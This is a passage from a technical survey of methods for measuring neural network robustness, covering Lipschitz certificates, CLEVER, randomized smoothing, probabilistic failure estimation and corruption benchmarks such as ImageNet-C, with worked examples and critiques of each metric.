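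Researchers can build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants they control, so that computing a certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nearly all standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, attention layers being the exception. The difficulty is in knowing the constant and getting radii large enough to be useful. A small constant is not evidence of robustness by itself, since halving all the scores halves both the constant L and the margin, which leaves the radius unchanged.

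Using the steepest slope within a ball around x, instead of the steepest slope anywhere, can give a larger certified radius. This local bound doesn't limit the slope outside the ball, so the certified radius can't exceed the ball's radius.

### CLEVER

For networks too large to verify, CLEVER estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. The constant equals the largest gradient norm of g in the ball (measured in the dual norm), and the gradient at any one point is easy to compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the procedure for one image and one rival class:

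1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the maxima.
4. Take the upper end as the estimate of L. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or 5 if that is smaller.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distributions. The reverse Weibull family suits quantities with an upper limit. CLEVER extrapolates to that limit in an attempt to account for gradients steeper than any in the sample.

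The paper's own results show that the score is not a lower bound, because it sometimes exceeds the distance to a known adversarial example. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, an attack found an adversarial example closer than the L2 score for up to 25% of images. For two other ImageNet networks, the highest share was 4%. The paper describes the excess as fairly small. In L∞, the scores never exceeded the attack distances but were far lower. With Inception-v3's least likely class as the target, the average score was 0.002 and the better attack's average distance was 0.011.

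*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the estimate can also fail completely. Suppose every pixel value is rounded to one of 256 levels before the network sees it. The network behaves almost as before and remains just as fragile. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER treats the model as constant. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant, as CLEVER's theory requires, but the estimate still fails because random samples almost always land on the flat parts.

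This is called gradient masking. It makes CLEVER unreliable, just as it does gradient-based attacks, although CLEVER was supposed to be independent of attacks. Goodfellow noted that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. He added that rounding errors can accidentally have the same effect as gradient masking, and that CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They stressed that the method is for developers who have full access to the network. It uses the raw scores, so saturated output probabilities don't hide the gradient. If there is a rounding step, the developer can round the image first and then compute the gradient of only the network that follows. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using the class with the second-highest probability as the rival.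 The average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated it.

The reply solves the problem when the developer knows about the masking step. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case, and his concern about unnoticed masking remains. Bosman and colleagues describe CLEVER as a way to provide formal guarantees, which is too strong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, more accurately lists it as a method for estimating local Lipschitz constants. The estimate can still be useful, because a large gap between the CLEVER score and the distance found by an attack may mean that a better attack exists.

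### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives robustness guarantees for large networks without analysing their layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier keeps its label at every point within an L2 distance of

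R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, because 99% of a standard Gaussian lies below that value. R is therefore about 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand when f has a flat decision boundary at a distance D from x. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than D toward the boundary, so p = Φ(D/σ) and D = σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving x by D in that direction puts it on the boundary, where the noise sends half of the copies to the other side. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

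The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies it and then deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it from N noisy copies of the input. They replace p with a lower confidence limit, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α. The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. At these settings, if 99% of the copies get the same label, using the confidence limit reduces the radius of 1.16 by only about 0.02. With 100 copies and the same 99% agreement, the certified radius would be only about 0.67. The risk applies to each input separately, so an evaluator who certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should allow for up to about ten invalid certificates.

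The formula also pessimistically assumes that all the copies that don't get the most common label go to a single rival. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of 0.23, while the simpler formula certifies nothing because p₁ is below 0.5. But using both probabilities requires confidence limits that hold for several classes at once. Delattre and colleagues report that earlier work split the risk α among the classes incorrectly, which undermines the stated confidence of its certificates. Splitting α = 0.001 equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is safe, but it gives each limit a risk of one in a million, which shrinks the radii. Their method groups the unlikely classes together so that it needs fewer limits.

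### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a model by its average certified radius (ACR), which counts a misclassified input as having a radius of 0. For example, a model that certifies all ten test inputs at a radius of 0.5 has an ACR of 0.5. A model that certifies two inputs at 3.0 and misclassifies the other eight has an ACR of 0.6, so it is more robust by this metric despite its 20% accuracy.

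*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is a general problem. The radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Small improvements on inputs the model already handles well can therefore outweigh large losses on others.

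They also proved that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Its p is 1 for every input that really has that label, so only the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. That limit is about 3.8σ at the usual settings, and it grows slowly but without bound as evaluators use more copies.

The number of copies can even reverse a ranking by ACR. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers at σ = 1 on a two-class test set with equal numbers of each class. One was constant, so it got half of the inputs wrong, and the other had p = 0.9 on every input. The constant classifier had the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It stays ahead with more than 200 copies.

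To test whether the same bias affects real models, the team designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards images with low p, shows the network the easy ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. The table compares this method with ordinary training on noisy images for CIFAR-10. The last four columns give the percentage of test images that each model certifies with the correct label at a given L2 radius.

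| Training | σ | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Favouring easy images | 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

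At each σ, the method that favours easy images had a higher ACR than any earlier method in the comparison. The model with the highest ACR in the table classifies only 42.0% of unperturbed images correctly. At a radius of 0.5, it certifies 36.5% of images, while the model trained by the same method with σ = 0.25 certifies 59.3%. The zeros in the table occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

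Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) alone, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

When papers use the same number of copies and the same α, the team recommends reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, whatever σ produced it. In the table, ordinary training achieves 50.0%, 23.8% and 6.0% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, while the method that favours easy images achieves 59.3%, 38.9% and 20.6%. The second method therefore has a real advantage at those radii, but at radius 0 it achieves only 76.6%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary training.

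When the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large N. One model is better than another under any certification settings if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of inputs with p above that threshold. If the two distributions cross, neither model is better in general.

### The largest certified models and radii

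*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to L2 certification. Smoothing works with any classifier, so the main obstacle to using it on a large model is the compute needed to run the model on all the noisy copies of each input. Lipschitz networks need only one run, but critics have long pointed to their poor results on large datasets such as ImageNet.

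*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certification to models with a billion parameters. It uses two L2 radii on ImageNet: 36/255 (about 0.14), the usual choice for Lipschitz networks, and 1, the usual choice for smoothing. The radii are so far apart that the team trained a separate model for each. Complete verifiers can handle only much smaller networks, and Bosman and colleagues write that these verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

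Smoothing has certified larger radii on ImageNet, but only for a minority of images. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the best models certified 44.0% of test images at a radius of 1.0 and 17.0% at 3.5. A perturbation of L2 size 3.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by just over two steps on the 256-level scale.

A certificate for L2 also implies one for L∞, because a change of at most ε in each of d values has an L2 size of at most ε√d. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that converting L2 guarantees this way gives state-of-the-art L∞ certificates. The conversion divides the radius by √d, so the same L2 radius gives a smaller L∞ radius on larger images. The L2 radius of 1.16 becomes an L∞ radius of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, but less than 1/255 on a 224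 × 224 colour image. Certifying 8/255 on the larger image would require an L2 radius of about 12. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, that requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

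## The probability of failure under random perturbation

A certified radius must hold for every perturbation in the ball, including those that would almost never occur by chance. An engineer whose camera is exposed to random noise rather than an attacker may care more about what fraction of the perturbations in the ball cause errors than about whether any do.

The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1 makes errors within an L∞ budget of 0.15, because its boundary is 0.143 away from the input. In two dimensions an L∞ ball is a square, and the errors fill a triangle in one corner, about 0.12% of the area. The classifier therefore fails the worst-case test, but a perturbation drawn uniformly from the square leaves its label unchanged 99.88% of the time, which gives a probabilistic robustness of 0.9988 at this input.

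Evaluators combine results across inputs either by averaging the failure probabilities or by computing the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most some tolerance κ. Suppose that on each input, model C fails under 1% of perturbations, while model D fails under every perturbation on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Both have an average failure probability of 1%. With κ at 2%, the share of inputs within tolerance is 100% for C and 99% for D, but with κ at 0.5%, it falls to 0% for C and stays at 99% for D.

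For the PRBench benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured the average probability of failure for CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.08 per colour value. The smaller limit is close to the commonly used 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% |
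| On adversarial examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% |

The attack defeats the ordinary network on every image, yet random noise of about the same maximum size rarely does.

The last two columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. If the other images count as failures, the ordinary network scores 92.6% at 0.03 and the adversarially trained one 83.5%, which reverses their order. At 0.08 the adversarially trained network leads again, by 82.1% to 72.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving the same wrong answer with and without noise isn't robustness. That is a good reason to count such images as failures, but excluding them hides the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

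### Plain sampling and the 3/n bound

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n random perturbations, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by n. When failures are rare, the count will often be zero even though the failure probability is above zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a bound of about 0.3%, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 4.7 billion trials.

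In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour to run five million perturbed copies of one image through a network with two million parameters. At that speed, three billion copies would have taken 25 days.

Those 25 days of testing would also cover only one image. An engineer could spread the same three billion runs over 10,000 images, perturbing each 300,000 times, but if one image in 10,000 always fails, a random set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. To bound the average failure rate over all inputs by 3/n, the engineer needs a new input for each of the n trials.

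### Sampling methods for rare events

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a second distribution q that produces failures more often than the real noise distribution p. To correct for this, it weights each perturbation r that causes a failure by p(r)/q(r) and averages over all draws, counting non-failures as zero.

Suppose a model fails when one Gaussian disturbance exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion draws. If the sampling distribution q is the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of six standard deviations, half of the draws fail, and a failure at exactly six gets a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A thousand draws then estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 8%.

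The method assumes that q covers every region where the model fails. If q misses one, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers a digit classifier with two layers of 20 units under Gaussian noise. To cover the failure region, a solver has to find the most probable failure in each of its parts, one at a time. Even for this small network, the paper calls the number of such points "huge".

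Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose q. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and notes that it copes better with many dimensions. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Their version needs a noise distribution and a score s that says how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the model fails when s reaches zero. The procedure, with their usual settings for small networks, is:

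1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that the top 10% reach, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move every copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

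Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, and fewer than 100 million runs of the network. The estimate is unbiased if s varies continuously and the random steps explore the whole region above each level. In practice the steps explore it imperfectly. If the failures lie in an isolated pocket and s does not rise near it, all the copies may climb towards a different region.

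Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 required properties could fail. Multilevel splitting found failures of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight of them despite using ten billion draws and about three minutes for each property.

If a model never fails, the levels keep rising without reaching zero, so the program stops once its estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, and returns zero. This result is a statistical conclusion and does not prove that the model cannot fail. The team also advised against relying on the method when there is a capable adversary.

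### RoMA

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, tries to estimate rare failures from about a thousand samples per input. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, took their inspiration from aviation, where engineers accept that a jet engine may fail and calculate how often. The method needs an input, a noise distribution, a budget and the model's confidence scores, but no access to its weights. It works as follows:

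1. Run the model on 1,000 perturbed copies of the input and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label on each copy.
2. Check whether these values follow a Gaussian distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
3. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value c by (c^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make the result as nearly Gaussian as possible. Test again, and return no result if the test still fails.
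4. Calculate how many standard deviations the failure threshold lies above the mean, and read the probability of exceeding it from the Gaussian.

Levy and Katz set the threshold at 60% confidence. They reasoned that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence was low, so they did not count a wrong answer at 55% confidence as a failure. For one image, the values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gave a robustness of about 96%.

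In a test on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.04, the average failure probability was 2.89% for cats and 0.61% for trucks. An engineer could use such differences to set a stricter requirement for stop signs than for parking signs. But these rates are high enough to measure without RoMA. With about 1,000 images per category and 1,000 copies of each, counting the failures would have given the averages without any assumption about their distribution.

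### What happens if the tail is wrong

The Gaussian assumption usually fails on the raw values. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed the normality test without the transformation. With it, RoMA returned a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The published averages leave out the remaining images, which may be more or less fragile than those included.

Levy and Katz write that the normality test guarantees the soundness of the scores. This claim is too strong, because passing the test means only that 1,000 values showed no clear departure from a Gaussian. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six, so the samples do not come near the part of the curve that determines the answer.

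Suppose the values follow a Gaussian that puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹, except that one perturbation in 10,000 causes a confident error. A sample of 1,000 perturbations has a 90% chance of containing none of these errors. RoMA would then estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10⁻⁴. A tail thinner than the Gaussian's would instead make a safe model look dangerous.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites comparisons between RoMA and exact methods. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On a language model whose input characters were randomly altered, the normality test often failed, but RoMA's robustness estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%.

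These comparisons support using RoMA for failure rates of a few per cent. They give little support for using it for failure rates of 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that rate.

*gRoMA* (2023) extends RoMA by averaging its scores over images of one category and adding an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 100 images per category, the scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. The 95% margin at that sample size is about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to establish that the categories differ.

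Levy and Perl propose certifying an emergency-braking camera to 10⁻⁹ in this way, but they report no measured failure rate for such a camera. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images at 99% confidence. Extrapolating the tail may reduce the number of perturbations needed per image, but not the number of images.

### Testing against a tolerance

In *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, Mu and Lim (2024) test, for each image, whether the model fails on more than a tolerated share κ of the perturbations in the ball. They also set an acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion, α. They draw perturbations uniformly and use the exact binomial distribution to calculate how unlikely the observed number of failures would be if the true rate were κ. They add samples until the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the rate is above or below κ.

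With κ at one in 10,000 and α at 5%, an image with no failures passes after about 30,000 samples, as the 3/n bound implies. An image whose true failure rate is very close to κ may need far more. The test assumes independent draws but nothing about the model or the shape of its confidence scores.

An ordinary network withstood an attack on only 1.25% of CIFAR-10 images, but on at least 84.20% of images, fewer than one random perturbation in 10,000 caused an error. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the figures were 47.07% and 82.90%. The two measures therefore rank the networks in opposite orders, though the gap on the second is small.

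### Tower robustness

In *Get Global Guarantees*, the same researchers (Mu and Lim, 2025) object that the tolerance κ is an extra parameter that needs its own justification, and that checking it from samples adds another, α. The result is then a statement about the probability of a probability, and an evaluator can raise a model's score by choosing a larger κ.

They propose *Tower robustness*, the probability that the model is correct when both the input and the perturbation are random:

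E[P(f(x + r) = y)],

where P is taken over perturbations r in the ball and E averages over inputs x with their labels y. The name comes from the tower law, which allows one to average within each ball first and then across inputs.

They bound it from below by (1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α), where q is the share of inputs that pass the test against κ. The two parameters appear again, but only as settings of the calculation, and smaller values generally give a tighter bound. At the default values of 0.1 for both, the bound is only 74% even for a model that passes every test. Part of this looseness comes from a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − α, which would raise the figure to 90%, but the published bound is still valid.

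On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best lower bound was just over 90.6%, for a network trained on random perturbations with extra weight on the hardest ones. Training on adversarial examples gave slightly above 80%. Tower robustness is accuracy under noise, so an evaluator could estimate it much more simply by perturbing each of the 10,000 test images once and counting the correct answers. This estimate would have a standard error of at most half a percentage point and would not require κ.

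Dropping the tolerance also loses information. Models C and D have the same Tower robustness of 99%, but an engineer can protect against D's failures by finding the 1% of inputs that cause them, while C can fail on any input. Unlike Mu and Lim, Levy and Perl favor the extra parameter. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system, much as society sets a speed limit. Mu and Lim's complaint is fair when researchers pick κ to compare models, but much weaker when a safety requirement determines it.

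### Exact counting

Because digital inputs take a finite number of values, a program can in principle count all the failures in a ball. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) translates a trained model into a C program, then uses one separate tool to turn the program into a logical formula and another to count the inputs in a given region that satisfy the formula, meaning those the model labels correctly. Dividing this count by the total number of inputs in the region gives the robustness. This weights every input in the region equally, which amounts to assuming uniform noise.

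They applied it to a decision tree for handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by one level. The balls around ten test images contained between about 10²⁴⁸ and 10²⁷² images. Robustness was 25.00% for the image of a 2 and 99.99% for five of the others. For three of those five, 10,000 random samples had contained no errors, which is unsurprising when the error rate is about one in 10,000.

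For the image of a 4, however, the count gave 99.99% and the 10,000 samples gave 63.58%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and the paper doesn't explain it. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two methods covered different sets of images, which is a reason for some caution about the word "exact".

Usman and colleagues also examined a small collision-avoidance network. The network satisfied one safety property on all 228 relevant test inputs, so the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below about 1.3%. By counting, they found that the network violated the property on 26% of the permitted region. Both results can be right, because the test inputs weren't a uniform sample of the region and the 3/n bound holds only for the distribution the trials were drawn from.

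The counters ran out of time on neural networks for images, even with simplified weights and some pixels fixed. Exact counting is therefore mainly useful for checking sampling methods on small models.

### Which noise?

Each of these methods gives a result for one distribution of perturbations, and most experiments use uniform noise in an L∞ ball. The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that few real disturbances resemble such noise.

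A camera that slightly overexposes a CIFAR-10 photograph might brighten every value by 8/255, which keeps the image within the customary ball. Uniform noise is very unlikely to produce this change, because it raises some values and lowers others, so the changes nearly cancel. The noise shifts the average brightness with a standard deviation of only about 0.08 of one colour level, and the chance that a random draw shifts it by even one level, let alone eight, is below one in 10³⁰. A model could therefore fail on every overexposed photograph and still have a probabilistic robustness of almost 1. Shadows and blur cause the same problem, since they also change neighbouring pixels together.

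Changing the noise can also change the score considerably. In PRBench, the ordinary network's probabilistic robustness at a noise setting of 0.1 was 61.65% for uniform noise, 44.20% for Gaussian noise and 43.24% for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Some of this difference is probably due to the strength of the noise rather than its shape, because Gaussian noise at 0.08 gave nearly the same result as uniform noise at 0.1.

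Comparisons between models may still hold when the noise distribution changes. The adversarially trained network had the highest score under all three distributions. This evidence is limited because all three change each pixel independently, so none resembles overexposure or a shadow.

The definition of the probability of failure doesn't require uniform noise, and multilevel splitting and RoMA both accept other distributions. For a braking camera, Levy and Perl suggest separate models of glare, lens scratches and the thermal noise of an ageing sensor, weighted by how often each occurs. Independent noise in every pixel may be a reasonable model of thermal noise, but engineers would need measurements to justify the models of glare and scratches. Levy and Perl concede that a badly chosen set of perturbations could produce a certificate that doesn't reflect actual safety.

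Their remedy for a failed normality test increases this risk. They suggest switching to a closely related set of perturbations for which RoMA's assumption holds, for example from random typing errors to substitutions in a language model's embeddings. They require the certificate to state what it doesn't cover, but users will still make typing errors, and a certificate for the substitutions doesn't show how robust the model is to those errors.

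## Accuracy under corruption and natural shift

Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, which independent noise in every pixel doesn't imitate. A corruption benchmark simulates such degradations with image-processing programs and measures how accurate a model remains. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, still list among the datasets for testing vision networks. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

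- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich apply 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, so a full test uses 75 altered versions of every ImageNet validation image. They discourage developers from training on these corruptions and supply four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning.

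### Mean corruption error

Let E₁ to E₅ be a model's error rates on one type of corruption at the five severity levels. The corruption error for that type is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

where AlexNet is an early image classifier that serves as the reference. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

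ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error as well as the mCE. It also notes that researchers have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, so small differences between published scores may mean little.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, so corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. DenseNet-121 is an exception, because it makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images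 (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%).

### Two models with the same mean

Suppose a smaller benchmark has three types of corruption. The table gives each model's error rate, averaged over the severity levels.

| Corruption | Reference model | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| Fog | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Brightness | 40% | 20% | 8% |

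Model E has a corruption error of 50% on every corruption type. Model F has errors of 30%, 100% and 20%, so its mCE is also 50%, although it misclassifies four out of five foggy images.

A failure like this is even easier to miss with 15 corruption types. Raising a model's corruption error on one type from 50% to 100% increases its mCE by only 3.3 points, the gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. An engineer who needs a camera to work in fog should therefore check the model's corruption error on fog.

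The choice of reference model can change a ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong, which is true if the aim is only to put the scores on a common scale. With a reference that always errs, the mCE is the plain average error, and E has a lower mCE than F (33.3% against 37.3%). If the reference model's error on brightness were 20% instead of 40%, F would have the lower mCE (56.7% against 66.7%), because its lead on brightness would count twice as much.

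### Severity levels have no common unit

Each type of corruption has its own setting, such as the density of the fog or the quality factor of the JPEG file, and the benchmark's designers chose five values for each. Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness are therefore not necessarily equally severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does.

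Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how hard a corruption type is overall, but it doesn't make severity levels comparable across types, because the formula first sums the errors over all levels. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images as noise gets stronger, and 70% at every level of blur. Both types then have the same divisor, although level 1 blur causes more errors than level 1 noise. Withstanding "corruption up to level 3" is therefore a different requirement for each type. For fog, an engineer could replace the levels with visibility in metres, which a weather station can measure.

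### Weighting alterations by how likely they are

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world. The mCE instead gives all 15 corruption types equal weight.

Which model is better can depend on how often each type of corruption occurs. Suppose that at one site, 90% of the corrupted images have altered brightness, 9% have noise and 1% have fog. Model E would misclassify 22% of them and model F about 10%. At a foggier site, with 40% brightness, 10% noise and 50% fog, E would misclassify 32% and F about 46%.

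The strength of each alteration matters as well as its type. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from the range of levels that could plausibly occur when someone acquires or processes an image. Their score is the share of this range in which accuracy stays at or above a threshold Θ:

robustness = (1 / (U − L)) × ∫ H(acc(l) − Θ) dl,

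where L and U are the ends of the range, acc(l) is accuracy at level l, and H is 1 if its argument is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

Researchers tested a classifier of breast tissue images against a threshold of 80% accuracy. It met the threshold across the whole range of compression, but across only 73.7% of the range of blur, 57.3% of the range of brightness and 43.8% of the range of Gaussian noise. A digit classifier met the threshold at about one of the 1,024 brightness levels tested. Testing so many levels is slow, so the researchers developed a method that focuses on levels where accuracy may cross the threshold. For noise on the tissue images, this method needed 56 levels and 39 minutes instead of 1,024 levels and almost 12 hours, and gave a result of 43.3%, compared with 43.8% from the full test.

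This score excludes implausible alterations but gives every level within the range the same weight. Suppose a model passes for brightness changes of up to 0.3 in a range from 0 to 0.5. Its score is 60%, and extending the range to 1 would halve it. If measurements showed that 95% of real changes were below 0.3, a score weighted by likelihood would be 95%, and adding levels that almost never occur would barely affect it. The only change needed in the formula is to replace the constant 1/(U − L) with the probability density of each level.

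### Stability without labels

Some metrics measure whether a model's output changes, regardless of whether it is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second dataset, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frame pairs in which the model's top label changes. For noise, they instead compare each frame with the clean image. ResNet-18's label flipped between 15.6% of adjacent frames when images gradually changed in scale. VGG networks, which did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C, could be at least as stable on these sequences.

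A flip probability requires labels as outputs, but many current vision models return embeddings. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, from April 2026, lists five properties that a metric over embeddings of length 1 should have:

1. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean less robustness.
2. Allowing more perturbations never makes the model look more robust.
3. It is 0 if every perturbed image has the same embedding as the original.
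4. It is 1 if some set of the perturbed images has embeddings that add up to zero, as they do when spread evenly in all directions.
5. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change it.

The fourth property is the one that smallest cosine similarity lacks. When rescaled to fit the first property, it gives three embeddings spaced evenly around the unit circle a score of 0.75 instead of 1. The proposed alternative, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings, which is 1 for these three. For a continuous setting such as fog density, the team computed the radius from five equally spaced values.

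One study measured six models from two families, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2, under nine types of perturbation. Vision transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size trained the same way. Larger models were generally less robust in the CLIP family but more robust in the DINO v2 family. Neither family was more robust under every perturbation. On ImageNet, the mean radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for its DINO v2 counterpart, but under defocus blur the radii were 0.108 and 0.146.

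The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for two classifiers built on these embeddings. The CLIP classifier matches images to class names, and the DINO v2 classifier has one extra layer trained on labelled images.

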